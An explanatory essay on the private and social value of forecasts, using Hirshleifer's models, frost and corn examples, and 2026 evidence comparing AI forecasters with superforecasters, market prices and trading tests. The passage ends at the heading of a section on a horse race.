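# Private Profit and Social Value When AI Forecasts Better Than People

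## What is a forecast worth to its owner, and to everyone else?

A forecast gives the probability of a future event, such as a frost tonight or a rise in interest rates next month. People can act on a forecast, as a farmer does who covers seedlings before a cold night, or bet on it in a stock market or on an exchange for event contracts. Acting on a good forecast usually prevents waste, while betting on it mostly moves money from whoever took the other side. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished the value of information to its holder from its value to the whole community in *Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information* (1967). *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) describes his model of an economy in which foresight makes one person rich and does nothing for the group.

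Artificial intelligence makes the distinction pressing because good forecasts used to be scarce. A forecast from a team of superforecasters (people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts) cost thousands of dollars and took weeks (Alexander, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). AI systems now roughly match them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). The same systems can advise a farmer or place a bet. In September 2026, the investing app Public began to let customers set AI agents to trade event contracts for them (Grigera Naón, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, 2026).

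### The grower and the trader

Suppose a grower has a crop worth $100, and frost comes on 30% of nights. Frost destroys the crop unless the grower protects it, which costs $20 in fuel and labour. A grower who knows only this frequency compares a certain cost of $20 with an average loss of $30, and protects the crop every night. With a perfect forecast, the same grower protects it only when frost is coming, so the average cost falls to 0.3 × $20 = $6 and the forecast is worth $14 a night.

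On seven nights in ten, the forecast saves $20 of fuel and labour, which can be put to another use. The owner's average gain of $14 a night therefore leaves nobody else $14 poorer. The fuel merchant loses a sale but keeps the fuel.

A trader who owns no crop can use the same forecast to bet on frost. A contract priced at $30 pays $100 if frost comes and nothing if it does not. On a frost night the trader buys at $30, collects $100 and gains $70. On any other night the trader sells at $30, owes nothing and keeps the $30. The average gain is 0.3 × $70 + 0.7 × $30 = $42 per contract, three times what the grower saved. The person on the other side of the contract loses exactly that amount, so the gain is a transfer. The bet saves no fuel or crop unless a grower sees the price and learns from it.

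Real forecasts are sometimes wrong, and the errors hurt the grower and the trader differently. Suppose a forecast is right 80% of the time, on both frost nights and mild nights. The chance of frost is then 63% after a warning and about 10% after an all-clear, so the grower protects the crop only after a warning. Protection costs $20 on 38% of nights, and on 6% of nights frost comes without a warning and destroys the whole crop. The average cost is $7.60 + $6 = $13.60, which saves $6.40 compared with protecting every night.

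If the forecast is right only 60% of the time, the chance of frost after an all-clear is still 22%. Protection pays for itself whenever that chance exceeds 20%, so the grower protects every night as before and saves nothing. The trader still makes money by buying the contract at $30 after a warning, when it is worth $39, and selling it at $30 after an all-clear, when it is worth $22.

| The forecast is right on | Grower saves, per night | Trader gains, per contract |
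|---|---|---|
| 60% of nights | $0 | $8.40 |
| 80% of nights | $6.40 | $25.20 |
| 100% of nights | $14.00 | $42.00 |

In this example, the grower gets nothing from a forecast that is right less than about 63% of the time, because it wouldn't change what the grower does. The trader profits from any forecast that is right more than half the time, as long as the price stays at $30.

### The value of information

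Decision theorists call the grower's $14 the value of information. It is the expected payoff of someone who chooses after seeing the forecast, minus the expected payoff of the same person choosing without it. In symbols, if *a* is an action, *s* is the forecast received and *u* is the payoff:

V = E[ maxₐ E(u(a) | s) ] − maxₐ E(u(a))

For the grower, the first term is −$6 and the second is −$20. Both terms assume the best available choice, so a forecast that leaves the choice unchanged is worth zero, however accurate it is. Hirshleifer wrote that "[i]nformation is of value only if it can affect action."

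The second term also makes the value depend on what the person already knew. *The Value of Frost Forecasting* (Baquet, Halter and Conklin, 1976) estimated this value for orchards by simulating the nightly decision whether to protect the trees. Forecasts from the US Weather Service were worth $5.39 per acre per day over the season, and perfect ones would have been worth $8.57. The figure was $191.39 for a decision maker who started in complete ignorance. Most of that comes from the assumed ignorance, since anyone who knows roughly how often frost comes can already avoid the worst mistakes.

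V is never negative for a person who acts alone, because they can always ignore the forecast and take the action that would have been best without it. The best choice after each possible forecast is therefore at least as good as the old one, and so is the average over all of them. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell used this idea in a theorem that ranks sources of information. One source is more informative than another exactly when every decision maker, facing any decision, does at least as well with the first. The theorem has to cover all decisions because a forecast can be useless for one and valuable for another. The forecast that is right 60% of the time was useless to a grower whose protection costs $20, but it would save $4.20 a night for a grower whose protection costs $30.

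Blackwell's result assumes that people maximise expected utility and know exactly how reliable the source is, as *Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025) explains. More information can have a negative value for people who have only a partial idea of its reliability and dislike that kind of vagueness. The paper cites an experiment in which most subjects with this dislike behaved as if more information had a negative value for them.

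Blackwell's result can fail when people trade, even if they satisfy all of his assumptions. Suppose a grower who cannot protect a $100 crop buys one frost contract for $30 as insurance. On a mild night the grower keeps the crop and has spent $30. On a frost night the crop is lost, but the contract pays $100. Either way the grower ends with $70. Now suppose the seller learns that this grower has a perfect forecast. A request to buy then means that frost is coming, so the seller refuses, and the grower ends with $100 on mild nights and nothing on frost nights. The grower would rather not have the forecast. Ignoring it does not help, because the seller cannot check that the grower has ignored it.

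Frost doesn't depend on what the grower knows, so a lone decision maker can always ignore a forecast and be no worse off than without it. But other people change their offers when they learn, or suspect, that someone is better informed. When they don't suspect it, they lose, as whoever sold to the trader at $30 did.

### Private return and social value

The private return on a forecast is what its holder gains by making better decisions, plus what the holder takes from others by trading on it, minus what the holder paid for it. Its social value is the sum of everyone's gains and losses, minus the cost of producing it. Transfers between people therefore count in full toward the private return but cancel out of the social value.

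Suppose the perfect frost forecast costs $5 to produce, and whoever uses it pays that cost. The grower's private return and the social value are both $14 − $5 = $9. The trader's private return is $42 − $5 = $37, but the social value is −$5, because the trader's $42 gain is someone else's loss and the $5 is still spent. If a grower protects the crop and also trades one contract, the private return is $14 + $42 − $5 = $51 and the social value is still $9.

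If the forecast's cost rises to $40, the grower rightly doesn't buy it, since it would save only $14. The trader still buys it and makes a $2 profit, but the community as a whole ends up $40 worse off.

When a company charges $12 for a forecast that cost it $5 to make, the extra $7 is a transfer from buyer to seller and adds nothing to the social sum. Adding up dollars also misses the benefit of a contract that reduces risk. The grower who bought frost insurance at $30 made no money on average, but was better off with a steady $70. "Gains and losses" has to include that kind of benefit, or every contract between two people would appear pointless.

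### Reading a price as a probability

The trader's $42 depended on a price of $30, which the example used because it is the average payout of a contract that pays $100 on 30% of nights. A prediction market is an exchange for contracts of this type, which pay a fixed sum if an event happens. On Kalshi, a federally licensed exchange in the United States, the sum is $1. If one trader pays 60 cents for "Yes", another pays 40 cents for "No", and whoever is right collects the dollar. Kalshi displays the 60 cents as 60%. As Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) point out in *Makers and Takers*, this implies that events priced at 60 cents should happen 60% of the time.

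Whether they do is partly a question of theory. In 2004 the economist Charles Manski asked what logical basis there was for treating such a price as a probability. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with a model in which each trader has some wealth *y* and a personal belief *q* about the chance of the event. Traders are cautious in a standard way (they maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth), and at a price π each of them wants to hold

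x = y (q − π) / (π (1 − π))

contracts. A trader who believes the chance is above the price buys, one who believes it is below the price sells, and the size of the order grows with the gap. Someone with $1,000 and a belief of 40%, facing a price of 30 cents, buys about 476 contracts for about $143. Purchases equal sales at only one price, which is the average belief, with each belief weighted by the wealth behind it. If one trader has $3,000 and believes 20%, and another has $1,000 and believes 60%, the price settles at 30 cents.

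The price matches the average belief exactly only for that form of caution. In Manski's own example, traders do not mind risk and stake everything they have, so a price of 33 cents marks the 67th percentile of beliefs, which can be far from the average. For more ordinary degrees of caution, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found gaps of about a percentage point or less when beliefs spread over a ten-point range, with the largest gaps near 0 and 100%. They also tested the idea on the 2004 American election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while 62% of people in polls thought Bush the likelier winner. The two numbers are compatible, because many people can each think a result slightly more likely than not. Wolfers and Zitzewitz worked out which spreads of belief would produce both numbers, and under every spread they tried, the average belief was close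 to 55%.

A market price can be wrong even if it reflects traders' average belief. Bürgi and colleagues compared prices with outcomes for 46,282 Kalshi contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. Events with higher prices happened more often, and prices became more accurate as closing time approached. But the cheapest contracts won too rarely, so a price of 5 cents overstates the chance of the event. People who bought at under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined 23 million Kalshi trades on sports results and found that prices matched the frequency of wins almost perfectly in the middle of a contract's life but strayed from it sharply near the end. It also found that bets combining several games cost more than the prices of the separate games would justify. For most contracts at middling prices, the price in cents is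 a fair approximation of the event's percentage chance.

### Edge

A trader can profit from a forecast only if it is more accurate than the current price. The difference in accuracy is the forecast's edge, and even an excellent forecast can have none. Suppose the frost contract already trades at $100 before every frost and at $0 before every mild night. A grower who reads the price saves the full $14 without paying for a forecast. A trader with a perfect forecast earns nothing, because there is nobody left to trade with at a wrong price.

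Edge is linked exactly to profit if accuracy is measured by squared error, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it does not). If frost comes 30% of the time, a constant forecast of 0.3 has an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and a perfect forecast has an error of zero. Suppose a trader with the perfect forecast deals in $1 contracts priced at 30 cents, in proportion to the gap between forecast and price, buying 0.7 of a contract when frost is coming and selling 0.3 of one when it is not. The average profit is 0.3 × 0.7 × 70 cents + 0.7 × 0.3 × 30 cents = 21 cents, which equals the reduction in squared error. The equality holds at any market price for any trader who sizes bets this way with a well-calibrated forecast, meaning that of the events it puts at 40%, 40% happen. Disagreeing with the price is not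 enough to make a profit. A forecaster who says 50% when the price is 30 cents and the true chance is 30% will buy and, on average, break even at best.

A forecaster can profit from a better forecast only if the edge exceeds trading costs. In May 2025, a Kalshi market on whether American consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April offered "Yes" at 32 cents and "No" at 72 cents, so buying both cost $1.04 for a guaranteed payout of $1. Bürgi and colleagues report that, in the period they studied, Kalshi also charged people who accepted an existing offer a fee of 7% of P(1 − P) for a contract with price P, which adds about a cent and a half on either side. With that fee, a trader accepting those offers could expect to profit only by correctly judging that the chance was above roughly 33.5% or below roughly 26.6%.

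## Does AI forecast better than people and market prices?

The best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people. But a trader needs an edge over the current price, which already reflects what many informed people believe, and the evidence that AI systems have one is much weaker.

### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that makes it gather evidence before it answers. The company Cassi AI built one that starts by splitting a question into sub-questions and writing search queries. The program retrieves recent documents, drops irrelevant or outdated ones, and passes the rest to several models, which each give a forecast. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final probability, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

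Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs simpler bots to compare models. Each bot searches the news, puts the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, asks the model for five forecasts and combines them. The prompt has the model write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to happen. It also includes advice to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. In all eight pairs of bots that used the same model with different amounts of reasoning, the bot that reasoned more scored better. Switching between search services made no clear difference.

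For his July 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a commercial system from the start-up FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. After five minutes and $8 in credits, the system gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources. A rival system from the start-up Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The three forecasts are similar, but nobody can score them until 2040.

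Machines can do far more research than people in the same time. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, likens half an hour of a language model's research and analysis to a week of a human forecaster's. For a question about an Ethiopian election, Preseen's system read the Amharic results in the election board's PDF files. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, thought in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on political questions, but reversed that view in August 2026.

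### How to score a forecast

Most tests use the Brier score, which is the squared error from the frost example averaged over many questions. A forecaster who says 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. If events forecast at 80% happen 80% of the time, their average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores zero.

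The score depends on how hard the questions are as well as on the forecaster's skill, since anyone can score close to zero by predicting that the sun will rise. Testers therefore compare forecasters on the same questions, or subtract a measure of each question's difficulty.

Testers also need questions whose answers don't exist yet. When a system is tested on past events, its search tools can return pages written afterward that reveal the answer. Several papers that reported AI systems beating superforecasters used past events. For this reason, Metaculus explains in *AI forecasting in 2026*, it does not accept those papers as conclusive.

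### Accuracy against people

The Forecasting Research Institute's test, ForecastBench, avoids the problem because all its questions are about the future. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from public records such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One market question was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup.

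In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, meaning that the test could not detect a difference, though one may exist. The highest-ranked AI system, Cassi's, had a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system also became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

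This comparison rests on little human data. Only 39 superforecasters took part, and they made their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024. Of the market questions they answered, 57 have been settled, while AI systems have answered up to 3,076 settled market questions from later rounds. Because the two groups had no questions in common, the institute has to correct for difficulty, and it acknowledges that the correction becomes less reliable with time.

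The superforecasters' 2024 result may also understate what they can do. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly revised their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update as news arrives, and a randomised trial found that teams do better than individuals. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer.

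The institute notes that dataset questions favour machines, because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before. Good Judgment says some market questions are of this kind too, including the one about Messi and another about whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December.

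The Metaculus tournaments provide a more recent comparison, with professional forecasters ("Pros") and bots answering the same questions in the same season. Between January and April 2026, ten Pros and 173 bots took part. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their scores on 198 questions that the Pros did not answer, then compared the team of bots with the team of Pros on 99 others. It hid the Pros' forecasts so the bots could not copy them.

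Metaculus compares the teams by dividing the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, then multiplying the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A score of −20 for the bots means that when they gave the actual outcome 50%, the Pros typically gave it about 61%.

| Season | Bot team's score against Pros | Pros' probability where bots gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
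| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 56.0% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 54.7% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59.7% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 61.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 50.1% |

The Pros were still ahead in both 2026 seasons, but by so little that luck could explain it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. However, one season has too few questions to settle whether AI or the Pros forecast better. In spring, the margin of error ran from AI being about 5 points behind the Pros to about 2 points ahead.

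Individual Pros did better against individual bots. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. All 274 bots together scored −12.08 against the Pros.

Metaculus also runs an open contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which Preseen's system came third in spring 2026. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the unfinished summer Cup. De Neufville compares these contests to exhibition matches because they are less strict than a direct test. By November, Alexander judged that AI forecasters equalled or beat top people on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to still expected superforecasters to do better on questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?"

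### Accuracy against market prices

Market prices are a high standard for AI forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts on four platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

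ForecastBench makes it possible to check whether AI systems improve on such prices. Each market question comes with the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so any forecaster can copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 423,396 settled forecasts to see who did better than the market. As of 11 August 2026, 527 forecasters had enough settled questions to test, and 442 of them were significantly less accurate than the price. After a correction for multiple tests, none was significantly more accurate.

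Only two forecasters came close to clearly beating the market price. Cassi's system had an average Brier score 0.022 below the market's, and the superforecasters' median was 0.017 below it. Each result would be statistically significant if it were the only test. However, about 90 forecasters were not clearly worse than the price, and luck alone would make about two of them look this good. Luck is a less likely explanation here because others had singled out both Cassi and the superforecasters before Dominus ran the tests.

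If the lead is real, a well-calibrated trader with a lead of 0.02 would earn about 2 cents per question before costs, using $1 contracts and bets sized as in the frost example.

Dominus says the benchmark compares forecasters with the price they were shown, but it scores them against the price on the day forecasts are due, ten days later. That is unfair to a forecaster who saw only the older price, but it is the right standard for a trader, who has to buy or sell at the current price. The older price was also hard to beat, since 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than copying it would have.

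ForecastBench also runs its own models, without search tools, on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus reports their results on an index where higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so almost all of their accuracy came from the price. Their adjustments to the price made the forecasts worse, since copying it unchanged would have scored 70.9.

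High scores on market questions can therefore reflect the market's knowledge. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Several high-ranking systems submit forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price on more than 40% of questions. Dominus notes that this doesn't prove copying, because a system could reach the same number independently. Whether or not it was copied, a forecast that equals the price has no edge over the market.

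The *Financial Times* compared an AI system with both the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the system only matched the market. According to its written reasoning about the April 2026 decision, the system relied heavily on trackers of market expectations.

People can sometimes beat market prices. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 US Senate races from the day before the November 2026 election. Good Judgment's superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086, better than Polymarket's 0.101. One race was still undecided, but the superforecasters stay ahead whoever wins it. In Iowa, they gave the Democrat a 52% chance while Polymarket gave 43%, and the Democrat won. But races on the same night tend to swing the same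 way, so these 16 are much weaker evidence than 16 unrelated events.

### Trading tests

Trading with money adds costs and decisions about when and how much to bet. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and its own positions, and could search the web, keep notes and trade. It could put at most 15% of its account into one market. On Kalshi, all models chose from the same 29 series of markets. From 9 February they also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for markets to trade.

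| Model | Kalshi, 12 January – 9 March | Polymarket, 9 February – 9 March |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 (early version) | −20.0% | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 0% (no trades) |

In the month when the models traded on both exchanges, they lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the models chose better markets on Polymarket or found more favourable prices there. No model made a profit on either exchange, so the smaller loss on Polymarket is not a sign that the models had an edge over the market.

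Some of the losses came from the cost of trading. The gap between buying and selling prices on these exchanges is often 2 to 5 cents, so a model that buys at 50 cents might immediately be able to sell only at 48, a 4% loss. The models made 2,916 trades on Kalshi. Models whose first bet on a market was more often right tended to end with more money, but doing more research was not associated with better results.

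Results for stocks are similar. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six models trade 56 large American stocks in a simulation. Beta is a portfolio's exposure to the market as a whole, which pays off whenever the market rises. Only alpha is evidence of skill at picking stocks. It is the return left after subtracting what the portfolio earned from that exposure and from favouring particular styles, such as fast-growing companies.

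Simulations on past prices can easily show excess returns that aren't real. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a stock after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the simulation matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.067% when it used each headline's publication time. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines published after the market closed. A model may also have learned the outcomes from its training data. Given no data, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked stocks' 2022 moves with a correlation of 0.69 to the actual moves, but only 0.25 for the period after its training data ended.

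Wang therefore released headlines minute by minute and tested the models, both with and without company names, in three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the decline of 2022, and the rally from January to November 2026. Each model started with $100,000 and made decisions every fifth trading day. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. Exposure to the market and to investment styles accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. The average decision ranked at the 54th percentile against the same decision with a random stock from the same sector, where luck would give the 50th. The models bought the stocks with the most positive news, but the two that Wang also tested without headlines earned just as much without them.

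Neither study tested Anthropic's Claude Fable or specialised forecasters such as Preseen's, whose founder reports large trading profits. Prediction Arena tested newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) only in a three-day trial with simulated money, and luck alone could move returns by 5% in that time. Wang used more recent models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) along with the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.2 3B. But these are small and mid-size models, and they saw at most three headlines per stock and could not search for more.

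### How much accuracy is left to gain

Better models will improve forecasts only if events are more predictable than current forecasts reflect. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes at length in the July essay, argue that forecasting has a high "irreducible error", meaning the error that even the best forecaster can't remove because events are partly random. No one can average a Brier score better than 0.25 on tosses of a fair coin. Kapoor and Narayanan think trained people are already near this limit for geopolitical events such as elections. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially when those people work in teams and use simple tools.

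The disagreement is about how much of today's uncertainty comes from ignorance that better research could reduce. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of a hundred events and 80 of them happen, the average Brier score is 0.16, where lower is better. That is the best possible score if each event really had an 80% chance, but the best possible score is much closer to zero if better research could have shown which events would happen.

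A 2010 study offers some support for a low ceiling on forecasting accuracy. Daniel Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets were only 3% more accurate than simple statistical models for American football games, and 6% more accurate for films' box-office takings. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that sport is a poor guide because leagues try to keep contests even, for instance with salary caps that stop the richest teams from hiring all the best players. The film model already used the number of screens a film would open on and how often people searched for it, which left less for the markets to add.

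Geopolitics seems more predictable than sports. Metaculus's Pros improve on a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the prediction markets in the sports study. The sports figures therefore can't be used to set a limit on accuracy in geopolitics, though the comparison doesn't show how far the Pros are from the real limit.

Alexander estimates that limit by analogy, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 0, the best AI forecaster about 30, professional forecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models, it would reach 56. If it improves on them by as much as Samotsvety, a small team of exceptional forecasters, improves on ordinary superforecasters, it would reach 65. If top forecasters are as far from perfect as top chess players appear to be, it would reach 85. Alexander admits the conversions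 involve rough guesses and some help from AI, but gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people. De Neufville also sees room for improvement, partly because current systems still fail to read some web pages that people can.

Alexander's three scores correspond to average forecasts of 54%, 56% and 62% for an event that will happen and that the market prices at 50%. Even the 54% average could matter to a trader, because it requires forecasts that are often far from the price. Suppose a market prices many events at 50 cents and half of them happen. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 64% on half the questions and 36% on the rest will give the events that happen an average forecast of 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36% ≈ 54%. A trader who buys "Yes" at every 64% forecast and "No" at every 36% forecast gains an average of 14 cents per 50 cents staked, before costs, as long as the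 price stays at 50 cents.

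## How can foresight enrich one person and help nobody?

In 1971 Hirshleifer showed that the profit from foresight can be a pure transfer even in a whole economy, where people own real goods, plan for the future and trade in perfect markets. One person who knows the future grows much richer in this economy, but if everyone knows it, nobody gains.

### An economy with one crop

The economy has one good, corn, and two dates, this year and next year. Everyone has 100 units of corn this year. Next year each person will have 200 units if the weather is good (probability 0.6) and 80 units if it is bad (probability 0.4). Nobody can store corn or grow more of it.

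People can trade claims on next year's corn. A good-year claim delivers one unit if the weather is good and nothing if it is bad, and a bad-year claim does the reverse. These claims work like the frost contracts, except that the price and the payout are both in corn.

Hirshleifer assumes that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of what a person eats, so going from 50 units to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 200. Expected utility, the average satisfaction a person can look forward to, is then

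U = ln(corn this year) + 0.6 × ln(corn in a good year) + 0.4 × ln(corn in a bad year)

If everyone eats what they start with, U = 4.605 + 0.6 × 5.298 + 0.4 × 4.382 = 9.537.

Everyone has the same corn, tastes and beliefs, so prices must settle where nobody wants to trade. Someone who eats 100 units gains about 1/100 from one more unit this year. A good-year claim has a 0.6 probability of adding a unit to 200, so its expected gain is 0.6/200 = 0.003. That is 0.3 times as much, so the claim costs 0.3 units of this year's corn. A bad-year claim has a 0.4 probability of adding a unit to 80, so its expected gain is 0.4/80 = 0.005 and it costs 0.5 units. The bad-year claim costs more, even though a bad year is less likely, because corn is scarcer then. Unlike prices on Kalshi, these prices can't be read as probabilities. At these prices, each person's corn and claims are worth 100 + 0.3 × 200 +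 0.5 × 80 = 200 units of this year's corn.

### One person learns next year's weather

Now only one person finds out for certain what the weather will be. If the year will be good, this person's 80 bad-year claims are worthless, but other people still pay 0.5 units of corn for each. Selling them brings in 40 units, which buy 133.3 good-year claims. The person still eats 100 units this year, but eats 333.3 next year instead of 200. If the year will be bad, the person sells 200 good-year claims for 60 units, buys 120 bad-year claims and eats 200 units next year instead of 80.

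Before learning the weather, the person gives good weather a probability of 0.6, so expected utility is ln 100 + 0.6 × ln 333.3 + 0.4 × ln 200 = 10.210. The rise of 0.673 equals the gain from having 40% more corn at both dates.

Speculation is even more profitable. The person can put everything into the right claims and wait for the news to come out before deciding how much to eat this year. If next year will be good, 200 units of wealth buy 666.7 good-year claims at 0.3. Once everyone knows the weather, the price rises to 0.5 because each claim is now certain to add a unit to next year's 200. The speculator sells half the claims for 166.7 units to eat this year and keeps the other half for next year. If next year will be bad, the same wealth buys 400 bad-year claims at 0.5, and their price rises to 1.25 after the news.

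| Who knows the weather | Corn this year | Corn next year, if good | Corn next year, if bad | Expected utility | Same as extra corn at both dates of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 200 | 80 | 9.537 | – |
| One person, who swaps claims | 100 | 333.3 | 200 | 10.210 | 40% |
| One person, who speculates | 166.7 or 250 | 333.3 | 200 | 10.883 | 96% |
| Everyone | 100 | 200 | 80 | 9.537 | 0% |

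The speculator's wealth grows by a factor of 1/0.6 before a good year and 1/0.4 before a bad one. The reward therefore depends on how unlikely other people thought the event was, and it is the same whether or not anyone could do something useful with the news. The speculator would pay up to 98 of their 200 units for the forecast.

Before a good year, the speculator eats 66.7 more units of corn this year and 133.3 more next year, and the rest of the community eats exactly that much less. Spread over a thousand people, the loss is about 0.07 units each this year and 0.13 next year, which they would hardly notice.

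### Everyone learns next year's weather

Suppose instead that someone announces the weather to the whole community before anyone trades. If the year will be good, everyone would like to sell their bad-year claims, but nobody wants to buy. The price of a bad-year claim falls to zero and that of a good-year claim rises to 0.5. Each person still eats 100 units this year, then 200 next year if it is good or 80 if it is bad, so expected utility is still 9.537.

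Hirshleifer concludes that the community should pay an outsider nothing for this announcement. He compares spending on foresight to mining more gold for use as money, which uses up labour and equipment but leaves the community no richer, because prices adjust to the larger quantity. The price of a good-year claim rises by two-thirds on news that helps nobody, so a large market reaction is poor evidence that a forecast was useful.

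### Planting a crop that will fail

Foresight helps nobody in this economy partly because nobody can do anything about the weather. Hirshleifer therefore adds a small investment. Each person can plant one unit of this year's corn and get an extra 2.5 units next year. But they have to choose between a crop that grows only in good weather and one that grows only in bad weather. (One online copy of the paper gives the yields as 25 and 24. This is a scanning error, since only 2.5 fits the paper's totals of 202.5 and 82.5.)

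At the original prices, the good-weather crop is worth 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 units, less than the one unit needed to plant it. The bad-weather crop is worth 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 units, so everyone plants that one. Each person then has 99 units this year, and next year has 200 if the weather is good or 82.5 if it is bad.

Now one person learns that the weather will be good. The community would gain if this person planted the good-weather crop. But other people don't know the forecast, so claims to the bad-weather crop still sell for 1.25 units, which buy 4.2 good-year claims. The good-weather crop would yield only 2.5. The person therefore earns the most by planting the crop that will fail and selling it before anyone else learns the forecast. After selling all 82.5 bad-year claims, the person has 337.5 units next year, compared with 335.8 after planting the good-weather crop.

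A public announcement, by contrast, makes everyone better off. The price of a good-year claim jumps to about 0.5, the price of a bad-year claim falls to zero, and everyone plants the good-weather crop. Each person has 202.5 units next year instead of 200.

In this example, the public announcement is worth as much to each person as 0.4% more corn at both dates. Private knowledge is worth about 40% more corn to the one person who has it, even without speculation. Hirshleifer writes that the gain from taking other people's wealth will "surely" be far greater than the gain from better investment. The example doesn't prove that, because each person can plant only one unit in a hundred. The gap was much smaller for the perfect frost forecast in the first section, which was worth $14 a night to the grower and $42 to the trader. If growers could save enough by acting on a forecast, it would be worth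 more to them than to the trader.

### Why a speculator wants to publish

A speculator who has bought 666.7 good-year claims still has to sell half of them to eat this year. Those 333.3 claims sell for 0.3 units of corn each, or 100 units in total, if the news stays secret, and for 0.5 each, or 166.7 units, if the speculator publishes it before selling. Publishing therefore gains the speculator 66.7 units before a good year and, by the same calculation, 150 units before a bad one.

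The speculator thus has a selfish reason to publish the news, which is useful because other people can then plant the right crop. But the speculator will publish only after buying the claims, since publishing earlier would mean losing the profit. In an economy with nothing to plant, publishing is wasteful too, because it takes resources and doesn't increase output.

Stiglitz (1981), in *Information and Capital Markets*, adds that speculators profit from publishing news only if they can buy the asset first and others then believe the news. Buying first can be hard in a takeover. Shareholders can infer from a bid that the bidder thinks the company is worth more than the price, so they have reason not to sell. If every bid came from someone who had correctly spotted a bargain, no bid would succeed. Also, someone who has already bought gains just as much from a false story, as long as people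 believe it. Stiglitz sees this as a reason companies need outsiders, such as brokers, to certify what they say about themselves.

The holder of a forecast can also sell it. Hirshleifer thought this could be the most profitable option, because the seller's own corn no longer limits the gain. Buyers have reason to be skeptical, since anyone can claim to know the future. This is now a smaller obstacle for AI forecasters, because public tournaments score their forecasts and buyers can look up the results.

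### The horse race

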